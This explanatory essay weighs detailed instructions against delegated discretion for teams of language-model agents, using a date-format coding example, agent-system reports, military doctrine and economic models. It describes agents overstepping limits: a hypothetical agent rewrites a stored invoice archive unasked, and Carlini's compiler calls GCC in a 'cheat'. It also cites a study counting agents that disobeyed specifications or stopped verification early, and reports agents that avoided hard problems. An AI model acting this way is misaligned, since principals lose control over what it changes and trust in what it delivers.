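# How Much Discretion to Give AI Agents That Must Coordinate

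## What is left open when an agent is given a goal

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, chooses actions as well as words. The model receives a request, calls a tool (for example, to search the web, open a file or run a command), reads the result and chooses the next action. The cycle repeats until the model stops or the program reaches a limit. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) defines agents as language models using tools in a loop. Nobody writes out the sequence of actions beforehand, so even a closely instructed agent decides some things for itself.

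Large jobs are often split among several agents. Usually a lead agent divides the job and assigns the parts to other agents, which work in parallel and report back. On Anthropic's internal test of research questions, a lead agent with subagents outperformed a single agent by 90.2 per cent, though such systems used about fifteen times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as an ordinary chat. Anthropic thought coding was a poorer fit at the time because fewer parts of a programming job are separate. Engineers tried it anyway, and by early 2026 Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* described sixteen agents working on one program for two weeks.

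The principal is the person, organisation or agent that assigns the work and whose aims the work should serve. A lead agent serves a principal of its own and is also the principal for the agents below it. Every principal must choose how much to specify when assigning work. Discretion is the set of choices left to the agent that does the work.

Most of this choice is made in the brief, the text an agent receives with its part of the job. An agent that joins a job halfway typically can't see the lead agent's earlier reasoning. *SearchSwarm* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a web research system in which a subagent knows only what the brief tells it about the investigation. When the lead agent wrote a bare task instruction, subagents tended to search aimlessly or look up facts the lead had already confirmed. The designers therefore told the lead agent to explain why the subtask matters,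 what is already known, what is uncertain and which directions have failed. On 200 hard search questions, the model DeepSeek V3.2 scored 47.7 without delegation, 50.0 with a delegation tool but no guidance, and 57.7 with the full guidance. That guidance also covered when to delegate and how to cite sources, so the gain can't be attributed to the briefs alone.

Published checklists for briefing agents are similar, and the two described here leave out the steps the agent should take. Anthropic's lists an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. *Partial Routing* (2026), on delegation between stronger and cheaper models, lists the objective, the relevant files, the constraints, and the criteria for accepting the result.

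### Five things a brief can leave open

Suppose a company's software prints dates as 03/04/2026, which some customers read as 3 April and others as March 4. The head of engineering wants 2026-04-03 instead. A shared library contains the function that turns a date into text. A billing service calls it to print invoices, and a reporting tool calls it to label monthly reports. A lead agent has three coding agents for the job, all working at the same time on separate copies of the code.

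A brief can leave open what the goal means. "Change the date format" might cover only the dates people see from now on, or every stored record as well. A brief is underspecified when it fits several actions and the principal would accept only some of them. In Anthropic's early research system, the lead agent sent out instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent studied the 2021 crisis in car chips, while two others both investigated the supply chains of 2025.

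A goal can leave the method open. An agent could alter the library's existing function, or add a new one and move the billing service and the reporting tool to it. In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (1999), Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguished closed from open delegation. In closed delegation, the principal expects the agent only to execute specified actions. In open delegation, the principal specifies an abstract action or just a result, and the agent must find a plan. They thought open delegation was unavoidable in many cases because the principal lacks local information, meaning facts that the agent can see but the principal can't, or can't see in time. They added that some openness always remains because any agent has to monitor and adjust its actions as it works.

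A goal may also leave open which agent does which part. In the experimental agent teams described in Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the lead can assign each task to a named agent, or an agent can claim the next available task after finishing one.

A goal also leaves open which objects an agent may touch, which for coding agents mostly means files. The lead agent in *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), a project to turn physics into machine-checkable proofs, gives every sub-agent one set of files to edit and another that it may only read. Anthropic recommends that each agent on a team own different files, because two agents that edit the same file overwrite each other's work.

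Last, a brief can leave open when the agent should stop or ask. A cap on the number of steps settles this crudely. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) describes a finer rule, a "delegation envelope": the agent acts freely inside it, asks at its boundary, and outside it either passes the decision up or does nothing. When the agent can only estimate whether an action lies inside, it needs more confidence for more severe actions. Falcone and Castelfranchi noticed that an instruction such as "if it is the case, do this" may fix the action completely and still leave the agent to judge when the condition holds.

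The things a goal leaves open can vary independently. For example, an agent might be free to choose its method but allowed to edit only two files. Treating discretion as a single quantity hides most of what a designer decides.

### Detail is one matter, authority another

Whether a team has a leader doesn't determine how tightly its agents' work is specified. In the chip-shortage case, a central planner assigned all the work, but its goals were so loose that its subagents misread them. Carlini's sixteen agents had no lead and each decided for itself what to do next, but a strict protocol governed how they claimed work. An agent claimed a task by writing a text file into a shared folder. If two agents tried to claim the same task, the version-control software forced the later one to choose again. After claiming a task, an agent did the work, merged in the others' changes, submitted its own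 and removed the file.

How much a brief spells out is separate from who has the authority to decide. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, lists how prescriptive a request is as one feature of delegation and separately discusses whether the parties are in a hierarchy or are equals. Some decisions may even be fixed in ordinary software. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of coding agents, contrasts Codex CLI, where the model decides when to start a sub-agent and what to assign it, with a design where the surrounding program fixes which specialists the model can call.

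Practical reports are hard to learn from when they conflate the two dimensions. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes how the software company Cursor first gave its coding agents equal status and a shared file in which to claim tasks. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three, mostly because they waited for one another's locks. Even after Cursor replaced the locks, the agents made small, safe changes and avoided the hard problems. Cursor then separated planners, which create tasks, from workers, which complete them, and most of the coordination trouble went away. Lin concludes that the right amount of structure is "somewhere in the middle". But the change he describes gave planners authority over how to divide the work, while workers still resolved conflicts between their edits themselves. His account is therefore better evidence for having someone in charge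 of the plan than for any particular level of detail in the instructions. It is also a company's report on its own product, without a controlled comparison.

### One job, three briefs

The lead agent in the date job could write detailed instructions, which fix the steps and leave the agents little to decide:

> Library agent: in the date function, replace day/month/year with year-month-day. Billing agent: update the expected results of the invoice tests to the new format. Reporting agent: do the same for the report tests. When the library agent has finished, run all tests. Change nothing else.

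Or it could state the intent, meaning the result wanted and the reason for it without the method, and add bounds, which are limits on what an agent may do, decide or touch while it pursues that intent:

> Customers misread our dates and pay late. We want every date on new invoices and reports to appear as year-month-day. Choose your own method. Edit only the component assigned to you. Leave stored records as they are. Ask me before you go beyond these limits.

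Or it could send all three agents a bare goal:

> Get rid of the ambiguous dates in our software.

| | Full procedure | Intent with bounds | Bare goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the goal means | Fixed through the steps | Dates on new invoices and reports | Open |
| Method | Fixed | Open | Open |
| Who does which part | Fixed | One component each | Open |
| Which objects an agent may touch | The date function and the tests | Own component, but no stored records | Open |
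| When to stop or ask | Stop after the tests; nothing about asking | Ask before crossing a limit | Open |

Suppose the lead agent sends the full procedure. A line in the billing service builds invoice numbers from the year, which it gets by taking the last four characters of the printed date. This gives "2026" for 03/04/2026 but "4-03" for 2026-04-03. The lead agent has never read that line. The billing agent comes across it, but its brief permits no other change and makes no provision for a warning, so the team never uses what the billing agent found. Every agent carries out its steps, the tests pass because none of them covers invoice numbers, and the next batch of invoices goes out misnumbered.

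A general duty to report might not have helped. *Delegation Architectures*, Miller's paper on controlling unmanned military vehicles, describes five ways to delegate: by goal, by plan, by things to avoid, by things to achieve along the way, and by priorities. A subordinate who receives a plan must follow it "regardless of outcome" or report being unable to. The billing agent can follow its plan, so this rule does not require it to report. Its brief needed one more sentence, asking it to report anything the change would break. A writer of detailed instructions can add that sentence and still control the method.

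Given the intent and its bounds, the billing agent is free to repair the invoice numbers, but its changes can still conflict with another agent's. The library agent changes the date function to produce 2026-04-03. The billing agent may not edit the library, and its copy of the code still has the old function, so it adds a step that splits the date at the slashes and reverses the pieces. Each change works when its author tests it, but once the lead agent merges them, the billing service tries to split a date that has no slashes, and no invoice prints.

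Either change alone would have put the right date on the invoices. If each agent had left the matter to the other, the old dates would have stayed. This is an example of interdependence, the degree to which one agent's best choice depends on what the others choose. The broken invoices are a coordination failure, a bad joint result from choices that do not fit together, even if each is reasonable alone. The brief seemed to settle who would do which part by assigning one component to each agent, but it left open which component would do the conversion.

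The bare goal also permits deviation, which is action outside what the principal asked for or would have approved. Suppose one agent picks up the billing service, finds thousands of stored copies of old invoices with ambiguous dates, and rewrites them all. The other agents do sensible things, the pieces fit together and the software runs. But the company's copies no longer match the invoices its customers hold, and the head of engineering would have refused if asked. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) prohibits briefs of this sort with the rule "Never delegate 'fix everything'."

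An agent can deviate from a request without ill will. Falcone and Castelfranchi use the word "overhelp" for an agent that goes beyond the request to serve the principal better, and they consider this ability a mark of a real collaborator. They also note that the better an agent is at solving problems by itself, the more likely its result is to differ from what the principal expected. In the archive case, clearer wording would probably have prevented the deviation, but it would help less against bias, a systematic gap between what the agent pursues and what the principal wants. Tomašev and colleagues connect such gaps to the principal-agent problem in economics, and point out that an AI system can acquire one without any hidden agenda when its designers train it towards an imperfect statement of their objective.

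Coordination failure and deviation need different fixes. A message from the library agent to the billing agent would have saved the invoices but not the archive, and three agents in perfect agreement could have rewritten the archive faster. Agents that share the principal's aims exactly can still break the invoices, because each can have the right aims without knowing what the other is about to do.

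Carlini's compiler project seems to contain real instances of both. When his agents reached the Linux kernel, each of them ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents were no more useful than one. Carlini solved this with a new test rather than more detailed instructions. The test compiled most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random remainder with the new one, which led different agents to different bugs. The possible deviation is in what the agents delivered. Carlini had wanted a compiler written from scratch with no dependencies, but the finished program calls GCC for one stage of starting Linux on x86 machines. He says that Claude "cheats" there. The agents' own attempt at that stage had produced more than 60 kilobytes of code against a limit of 32. Lack of skill explains that shortfall, but Carlini still hadn't asked for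 the workaround.

### Where the positions part

Faced with these faults, some designers favour detailed instructions, reasoning that an agent with few choices has few chances to clash or stray. Others favour delegated discretion, in which agents are told the intent and whoever can see the situation chooses the method, as in the military doctrine of mission command. A third position, discretion within bounds, lets agents choose freely inside limits that the principal sets. Economists have built formal models of where such limits should lie.

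The disagreement depends on four questions. The first is whether interdependence calls for central instruction, or whether the library agent and the billing agent could have settled the conversion between themselves. The second is how far the long experience of delegation in armies and firms applies to AI. The third is what experiments on teams of AI agents show. Their results need careful reading because many of the experiments change the brief, the chain of authority and the amount of computation at once. The fourth is how agents use their discretion when they find something the brief did not cover, for example whether they repair the invoice numbers or rewrite the archive.

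## The case for detailed instructions

In the date job, the library agent and the billing agent both knew the intent of the change but still broke the invoices. Converting the date in the library or converting it in the billing service would each have served that intent, and knowing that customers misread the dates didn't favour either plan. Defenders of detailed instructions start from cases like this. Agents that share an aim still have to choose the same way of reaching it, and a written procedure settles which one before work starts.

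### Predicting the others without asking

James March and Herbert Simon developed this idea in *Organizations* (1958), a study of decision-making in firms and offices. They observed that much of what employees do follows "performance programs", routines triggered by familiar situations. For example, when an order arrives, a clerk checks the stock, fills in a form and sends a copy to the warehouse. The warehouse staff know the routine, so they can prepare for the form without asking what the clerk intends. March and Simon distinguished coordination by plan, which uses schedules set in advance, from coordination by feedback, in which people pass on new information as it arises. They argued that the more predictable the situation, the more an organisation can rely on plans.

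James Thompson's *Organizations in Action* (1967) matches three kinds of coordination to three kinds of interdependence. Bank branches rarely deal with one another, but they share a reputation and a balance sheet, which Thompson would call pooled interdependence. Standardisation is enough to coordinate them, because their work stays consistent if every branch follows the same rules. If one factory makes parts that another assembles, the interdependence is sequential, and the two need a plan that fixes who delivers what and when. An airline's flight operations and maintenance departments depend on each other, since maintenance supplies the aircraft that operations flies and operations returns aircraft that need repair. Thompson called this reciprocal interdependence and matched it with mutual adjustment, in which the parties exchange information while they work. Mutual adjustment takes the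 most communication and the most decisions, and standardisation takes the least.

Thompson's scheme favours instructions fixed in advance wherever they are sufficient, because they take less effort. But such standardisation needs situations that are stable, repetitive and few enough to match with rules, and where the work is reciprocal, no advance instruction can replace the exchange of information. A defender of detailed instructions can answer that the lead agent partly chooses how interdependent the work is. If the library agent does the whole conversion and the billing agent only updates its tests afterwards, the two agents work in sequence instead of having to adjust to each other. The full procedure in the date job divided the work this way and prevented the double conversion.

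### Work that a principal can check

A list of steps also lets the principal check what the agent did against what it was told to do. A reviewer of the library agent's work would expect one changed function, and a reviewer of the billing agent's work would expect changes only to the tests. Ordinary software could do most of these checks, because they don't require judging what a good invoice looks like. If the instruction is "Get rid of the ambiguous dates", the reviewer must first decide what good work would have been.

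Anthropic ran into this difficulty when it evaluated its research system. Two runs on the same question could take equally valid routes, one using three sources and the other ten, so the engineers couldn't grade a run against prescribed steps. Instead, they had a language model grade each result on factual accuracy, citation accuracy, completeness, source quality and efficient use of tools. Human testers also noticed that early agents consistently chose content farms, sites written to rank high in search results, over academic papers and personal blogs. Anthropic responded by adding instructions about source quality to the prompts.

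Checking an agent's steps is more useful when the principal suspects bias. An agent told to do whatever seems appropriate can defend almost any choice. An agent told to edit only two files might still edit others, but the principal can find out. However, such checks only catch departures from the instructions. In the date job, every agent followed its brief, so even a perfect audit of their steps would have found nothing wrong, although the misnumbered invoices went out.

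### When a rule pays for itself

Writing exact steps takes effort, and a principal might reasonably doubt that it is worthwhile. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, analysed the same choice for lawmakers. A speed limit of 50 miles an hour is a rule, because lawmakers set the limit before anyone drives. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, because a court decides afterwards what speed was reasonable. Kaplow argues that rules typically take more work to create, while standards tend to take more work to use, both for people deciding how to act and for whoever judges their conduct later. He adds that when people can easily find out what a rule requires, they are more likely to comply with it than with a standard whose content is decided only after they have acted.

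Let *R* be the extra effort of writing a rule instead of a standard, and let *s* be the effort the rule saves each time someone applies it. After *n* uses the net saving is *ns* − *R*, so the rule saves effort overall once *n* exceeds *R*/*s*.

Suppose the lead agent would use 60,000 extra tokens to read the code and write exact steps for changing a date format, and each agent following the steps would save 5,000 tokens by not working out its own method. The procedure would break even at 12 uses, and a company with 40 services to convert would save a net 140,000 tokens. With only three agents, the procedure would use 45,000 more tokens than it saved, but it would still be worthwhile if it prevented a single clash that would have taken more than 45,000 tokens to resolve. The argument from frequency therefore supports rules for routine work, while the argument from prediction can justify a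 rule that a team will use only once.

A rule can also give the wrong result. Lawyers call a rule overinclusive when it catches cases it shouldn't and underinclusive when it misses cases it should catch. Suppose that in a fraction *p* of its uses the rule gives the wrong result where a standard would have given the right one, and that each error wastes *c* tokens. The average saving falls to *s* − *pc*, and the break-even point rises to *R*/(*s* − *pc*). If an error wastes 40,000 tokens and happens in one use out of 20, the procedure needs 20 uses to break even instead of 12. If it happens in one use out of eight, the errors cancel the whole saving and the procedure never breaks even.

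AI's overall effect on these quantities isn't obvious. A language model can draft a procedure in minutes and a program can send it to a thousand agents, which lowers *R*. But a capable agent can work out its own method in seconds, which lowers *s*, and every agent has to read the longer brief.

Kaplow also distinguishes how detailed a law is from when its content is decided. A speed limit is a very simple rule, while a standard can list pages of factors for a court to weigh. Likewise, a designer can add ten considerations to a brief without deciding any of the agent's steps in advance.

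### Bombers that need tankers

Coleman (2023) makes the military version of this argument for air forces in *The Limited Utility of Mission Type Orders for ACE*. ACE stands for agile combat employment, the US Air Force's plan to disperse its forces so they are harder to target. A mission-type order tells a unit what to achieve and leaves the method to its commander. Coleman defends the air tasking order, which US air commands mostly use instead. A central operations center issues this order, which tells each unit both what to do and how.

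Coleman's argument rests on interdependence. A bomber that flies from the United States to the Arabian Gulf needs tankers, early-warning aircraft, electronic-warfare support and protection from enemy fighters. These come from different units and have to meet at a particular place and time. A wing commander who has lost all communications may understand the campaign's purpose perfectly and still not know when to launch. Aircraft are also scarce, so someone has to decide which missions go without them.

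Coleman's evidence comes from Afghanistan, where in 2019 the regional air command let its subordinate headquarters plan its own air operations under mission-type orders and report the plan to the center afterwards. Conditions were close to ideal. The headquarters had its own fighters, tankers, surveillance, electronic-warfare and transport aircraft, and a planning staff. It faced no hostile air defenses, and the nearest other area of operations was hundreds of miles away. The arrangement brought some efficiencies and seemed to make air support more responsive to local needs. In 2020 tension with Iran drew aircraft and staff away, and the headquarters could no longer plan by itself. Coleman concludes that mission-type orders become less useful as a headquarters needs more outside support and coordination.

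One episode is weak evidence for that conclusion, and Coleman reports no measurements of performance before or after. He had also commanded the operations center at Al Udeid in Qatar, so he knew the central system well and may have been inclined to favour it. The same article describes a second case, in Iraq and Syria, where the command issued more modest orders that let subordinates launch or reposition aircraft as a fight developed. Those orders also lapsed, which Coleman blames on turnover and reorganisation. Afghanistan lost staff as well as aircraft, so his explanation, dependence on outsiders, may be only part of why the experiment there ended.

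Kimmelman and Cantrell (2025), in *Macro-Management in the Air Component*, describe Coleman's article as the most notable dissent from a literature in favor of more delegation, and they side with the literature. They accept that strike aircraft need supporting aircraft, but argue that a commander can solve this problem by putting all the necessary types into one composite unit. One of their examples is the 7440th Composite Wing, which operated from Türkiye during the 1991 Gulf War. It had strike, electronic-warfare and transport aircraft, its own planners and its own area in northern Iraq. It received three broad tasks, while the daily tasking order directed units in the south.

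The example fits Coleman's condition rather well, since the wing succeeded with broad orders when it needed little from anyone else. Kimmelman and Cantrell would themselves keep the tasking order for missions that require a lot of orchestration. They also cite Air Force doctrine that missions requiring "consistency and uniformity", such as nuclear operations, don't suit a decentralised approach. So both articles support detailed orders for units that depend heavily on others, but they differ on how many units have to be in that position. A coding agent that owns every file its task involves resembles the composite wing, while the billing agent, whose invoices depend on a function in someone else's library, is closer to the bomber.

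### What happened in agent teams

The duplicated semiconductor searches were one of several faults in Anthropic's early research system. Lead agents started as many as 50 subagents for simple questions and searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist, and agents distracted one another with constant updates. In the version Anthropic described in June 2025, the lead agent started a group of subagents and waited for all of them to finish. While they worked, it couldn't redirect them and they couldn't coordinate with one another. This ruled out mutual adjustment within a round of work, so all coordination had to come from the briefs, which were written to Anthropic's checklist.

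Anthropic also specified how much effort to spend on a question, because agents judged this badly. Simple fact-finding gets one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls. A direct comparison gets two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research may get more than ten subagents with clearly divided responsibilities. These are rules in Kaplow's sense, and his analysis favors rules here because the system applies them to every question it receives.

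However, Anthropic did not prescribe how to search. It argues that nobody can set a fixed path for research in advance, because each finding changes what to look for next, and it describes its prompts as "good heuristics rather than rigid rules". Its account therefore supports detailed instructions about how to divide the work and how much effort to spend, but counts against detailed instructions about method, at least in research. Anthropic also does not report how much the fuller briefs improved results by themselves. The system ran on models from mid-2025, and stronger models may need less help judging how much effort to spend.

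MetaGPT, a system that Sirui Hong and colleagues introduced in 2023, came much closer to the full procedure. Its designers copied the standard operating procedures of a software company, with separate agents playing the product manager, architect, project manager, engineer and tester. Each agent had to give the next a document in a set format, starting with the requirements, followed by a design that specified how the components connect, a list of tasks, and finally code and tests. In Thompson's terms, this was sequential work coordinated by plan. The design document mattered most for avoiding clashes because, before any agent wrote code, it settled questions such as which component converts the date. MetaGPT was built for models that easily lost track of a long conversation and is now outdated, but designers still use pipelines with fixed roles.

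The largest body of evidence on what goes wrong in such systems comes from Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They collected 1,642 traces, records of what the agents wrote and did, from seven multi-agent systems that included MetaGPT. The conference version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* explains that expert annotators first built the list of failures from 150 traces. Their agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.88 on a scale that corrects for chance and on which 1 is perfect. The list has 14 kinds of failure in three categories:

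| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | about 44.2% | Repeating steps, not knowing when to stop, disobeying the task specification |
| Misalignment between agents | about 32.3% | Failing to ask for clarification, ignoring another agent's input, acting against one's own reasoning |
| Verification | about 23.5% | Stopping too early, checking incompletely or wrongly |

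The first row is mixed evidence that bad briefs are the leading cause of failure, though defenders of detailed instructions sometimes read it as proof. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes older figures that encourage their reading, with shares of 41.77, 36.94 and 21.30 per cent from about 200 traces, and labels the first category "specification issues". Within that category, repeated steps make up 15.7 per cent of all failures, and a clearer brief may do little for an agent that has lost track of its own progress. In another 11.8 per cent, the agent had the task specification and disobeyed it. Not knowing when to stop, at 12.4 per cent, is the only large item that an extra line in the brief might plausibly fix.

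The shares also depend on the sample. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), which studies agents that serve different principals, notes that Cemri and colleagues studied systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. Some of the failures they found, including repeated steps, do not arise where each agent keeps its own context.

Interventions are better evidence than a count of failures, and Cemri and colleagues tried two on ChatDev, another simulated software company. Clearer role descriptions raised its success rate by 9.4 per cent, which supports more detailed briefs. Adding a step that checked the program against the task's overall goal raised it by 15.6 per cent, which supports writing a check into the procedure. Their comparison of the two systems fits these results, since MetaGPT had fewer failures of design and of alignment between agents than ChatDev, but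 more failures of verification. Still, the systems differ in many ways besides the detail of their procedures, and both assign fixed roles, so the comparison can't show how either would do with a looser brief.

### A situation the procedure did not foresee

A procedure covers only the situations its author anticipated. The standard example in multi-agent research is Milind Tambe's simulated helicopter teams of the 1990s, whose preset coordination plans failed in unforeseen situations. Language-model teams have the same problem. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which agents worked in a fixed sequence. An early stage passed on evidence with little substance. Because each stage had received the expected kind of input, the procedure continued. The later stages did not check the quality of the evidence, and the team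 committed to a confident probability.

Defenders of detailed instructions have two replies, and the first is to revise the rule. After the misnumbered invoices, the lead agent adds a step requiring a search for every line of code that reads a printed date before a date format is changed. All later conversions benefit. Checklists in aviation and surgery improve this way, and it works well when the same kind of surprise comes back. But the revision comes too late for the first batch of invoices. If most surprises are new, revision lengthens the procedure without making the next failure much less likely, and each addition makes the rule more work to write while saving little extra work per use.

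The other reply is to have the agent stop and report, which leaves the decision with the principal. This is worthwhile whenever the delay does less harm than the agent's likely mistakes would, as when an hour's wait prevents a thousand wrong invoices. In a team, though, the delay spreads to other agents. Anthropic notes that a single unfinished subagent can block its whole research system, because the lead agent waits for the full group to finish.

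Stopping also requires the agent to notice that something is wrong. The billing agent's brief lacked a request to report anything the change would break. Such a request is a standard in Kaplow's sense, because the agent has to judge what counts as breakage, how far to look for it and whether a doubtful case is worth an interruption. A defender of detailed instructions can accept this much judgement, because the method stays fixed. An agent that judges badly will ask a needless question or fail to give a warning. The principal can tolerate needless questions as long as there are few of them.

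That condition depends on how much the center can handle. The air tasking cycle takes 72 hours, but the operations center can redirect aircraft as targets appear. Kimmelman and Cantrell acknowledge this flexibility but argue that a major war would overwhelm even a fully staffed operations center with flawless communications.

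## The case for delegated discretion

A procedure that tells agents to report surprises works as long as the center can learn of each surprise and answer in time. Defenders of delegated discretion think the center often can't, so whoever sees the situation should choose the method. In the date job, they would have let the billing agent repair the invoice numbers as soon as it found the line that builds them. But they still think the principal has to state the intent, rather than give only a bare goal.

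### Knowledge that stays with the work

Hayek (1945) gave the classic version of this argument in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, an attack on central economic planning. He granted that a committee of experts might hold the best scientific knowledge. But production also depends on "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a partly idle machine, surplus stock that could cover a supply interruption, or a cargo ship about to sail half empty. Almost everyone knows some facts of this kind that nobody else knows. Others benefit from those facts only if the person who knows them makes the decisions that depend on them, or actively helps to make them.

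Hayek gave two reasons why it isn't enough for everyone to report what they know to a planner. The first is that circumstances change. If they stayed the same, a planner could collect the facts once and plan years ahead, but a factory keeps running because people adjust it every day to things they didn't know the day before. The second is that a central authority works from statistics, which lump together items that differ in place or quality, and the decision may depend on those differences. The lead agent in the date job faces this second problem. A report that 40 files in the billing service use dates is accurate, but it leaves out that one of them builds the invoice numbers.

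Hayek's argument is weaker for software than for an economy, because a lead agent can read the code instead of a summary. But reading all of it would repeat much of the work the lead agent wanted to delegate, and some facts, such as the result of a test or a search, don't exist until the work begins. So the argument is strongest for research and repairs, where each finding changes what to do next, and weakest for a small, stable program.

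Hayek also saw that the "man on the spot" can't decide well from local knowledge alone, because he needs to know enough about the rest of the system to fit his decisions into it. In a market, he gets that information from prices. If tin becomes scarce, its users only need to know that it costs more, not whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. Agents on a software team have no such signal. The billing agent had all the local information it needed about invoices, but it didn't know that the library would supply dates in the new format. Hayek's argument therefore supports discretion only where there is some way for such information to reach the agent that needs it.

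### Mission command

Armies have also had to decide how much discretion to delegate, under harder conditions. The U.S. Air Force's *Mission Command* (2023) traces this approach to the *Weisungen* (roughly, "instructions") of Helmuth von Moltke, the nineteenth-century chief of the Prussian general staff. Moltke thought war had become too confused for a distant commander to direct in detail, so he gave subordinates an overall intent and let them choose how to achieve it. His rule was that orders should tell subordinates only what they could not find out for themselves.

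In the Air Force version, a commander's intent states the operation's purpose, the desired end state, what the force must accomplish to get there, the constraints and the acceptable risk, but not the method. When orders no longer fit the situation, or an unforeseen opportunity appears, the subordinate should act within the intent instead of waiting. The Air Force calls this disciplined initiative. It also warns commanders that fixed limits on the risk a trusted subordinate may take can stop that subordinate from reacting in time. Someone who prefers discretion within bounds would put more weight on the limits.

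An intent can be very short if its reader already has the skills and context to act on it. On 11 September 2001 Lieutenant Colonel Marshall Webb was on the US east coast with seven special-operations helicopters. For the next seven days he and his crews worked from the order "go help Americans". They flew rescue and medical teams to the World Trade Center and the Pentagon, coordinated with the federal emergency agency, and didn't ask headquarters for further guidance. The order's wording is as vague as "Get rid of the ambiguous dates in our software", but the crews already knew how to fly such missions, and nobody that week needed the purpose explained.

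Air Force doctrine also describes the harm that can result when a center keeps decisions to itself. In March 1994, French peacekeepers near Bihac in Bosnia came under artillery fire, and two NATO attack aircraft arrived within minutes of their request for help. The UN official who had to approve the strike delayed for several hours while he sought a political solution. Many soldiers suffered injuries in the meantime, and by the time he agreed, bad weather and other delays forced NATO to cancel the mission. This is a serious objection to having agents stop and ask, but not a decisive one, because a principal may have good reason to keep a decision with large political consequences, and the doctrine doesn't discuss what an early strike might have led to.

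If a center revises its detailed instructions after each surprise, as their defenders could also propose, it still has to listen to the people who follow them. In 1972, during the Vietnam War, planners in Nebraska sent B-52 bombers against Hanoi in successive attacks from the same direction, at the same altitude and out by the same routes. They even fixed the angle at which a bomber should turn after releasing its weapons. The crews knew that these orders contributed to their losses, but headquarters would not take their advice. The North Vietnamese shot down or damaged 24 bombers. The Air Force chose these episodes to illustrate its doctrine, and they don't establish whether mission command improves results in general.

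Mission command also requires competent subordinates, and the U.S. Air Force accepts that a commander may keep decisions that subordinates lack the ability, knowledge or awareness to make. Commander and subordinate have to trust each other, and that trust can't be commanded because people earn it through shared experience. They also need a shared understanding of the situation, their unit's abilities and each member's role. *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*, a U.S. Army news item on the army's revised doctrine, lists seven principles, starting with competence and trust. In the same item General Townsend, who ran army training, admits that many soldiers find mission command "confusing or insincere", because practice often differs from doctrine.

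### Why a subordinate would look for better options

Hayek's local facts are often easy to see, but other useful facts take effort to find. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) asked how the right to decide affects that effort. They distinguished formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over it. A principal who knows little about a matter will usually approve what the subordinate proposes, because choosing blindly could be worse. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

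In their model, a principal and an agent must choose one of several projects that look alike at first, some of which would do serious harm. Each can make an effort to learn what every project is worth. The principal succeeds with probability *E* and the agent with probability *e*. The principal gets *B* from its own favourite project, and the agent gets *b* from its own. Their aims partly overlap, so the principal gets *αB* from the agent's favourite and the agent gets *βb* from the principal's. Both *α* and *β* lie between 0 and 1, and when both equal 1 the two parties agree completely.

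If the principal keeps formal authority, the agent's findings matter only when the principal has learned nothing, so the agent's marginal gain from effort is (1 − *E*)*b*. If the principal delegates, an informed agent always gets its favourite project, while an uninformed one gets the principal's favourite with probability *E*. The marginal gain is then (1 − *βE*)*b*, which is larger whenever *β* is below 1. An agent that expects to be overruled therefore searches less hard for good options, and delegation restores some of that effort. The drawback is that the principal more often ends up with the agent's favourite.

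For example, suppose *B* is 100, *β* is 0.5, and the principal knows the projects half the time whether or not it delegates. Suppose also that the agent's effort costs lead it to choose *e* = 0.8(1 − *E*) under the principal's authority and *e* = 0.8(1 − *βE*) under delegation. The agent then becomes informed 40 per cent of the time if the principal keeps authority and 60 per cent of the time if it delegates. Before subtracting the cost of the principal's own effort, keeping authority is worth 50 + 20*α* to the principal and delegating is worth 20 + 60*α*. If *α* is 0.9, delegating is worth 74 and keeping authority 68. If *α* is 0.5, delegating is worth 50 and keeping authority 60. The two are equal when *α* is 0.75, so the agent's extra initiative benefits the principal only if their aims are close enough to put *α* above that level.

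Aghion and Tirole found that a principal who is already very well informed should keep the decision, because the agent's initiative then adds little. They also found ways to encourage initiative without giving up formal authority. A principal who supervises many people, must decide quickly, or has a reputation for intervening only in important matters will overrule subordinates less often, so they will work harder on their proposals.

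Authority also affects what the agent reports. When the principal has authority, the agent gains from sharing information that would make the principal's own search easier only if *β* is greater than *e*, because a better-informed principal will overrule the agent more often. An agent with the right to decide gains from a well-informed principal, who can offer a good option when the agent has found none. This complicates the plan of fixing the method and asking the agent to report problems, because an agent whose aims are far from the principal's may do better by keeping quiet. The result can reverse when sharing takes effort and their aims are close, because a well-informed agent with authority may not bother to share.

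The model assumes that effort costs the agent something and that the agent has its own stake in the outcome. Neither is obviously true of a language-model agent, so it would be rash to assume that one would try less hard after being overruled. But a detailed brief can limit an agent's search even if the agent has no such motive. An agent told only to update the invoice tests has no reason to read the rest of the billing service. In the date job, the agent came across the faulty line, but another run of the same agent might never have opened that file.

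### What fills the gaps in an instruction

Even a principal with unlimited patience could not write an instruction for every case. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares this problem to that of writing a complete contract, which would fix what each party must do and receive in every possible state of the world. Actual contracts are incomplete because people can't foresee every circumstance, thinking through and drafting more terms takes effort, and courts can't verify some of the facts that matter. For example, "deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and I'll pay you $200" doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or peas that arrive rotten.

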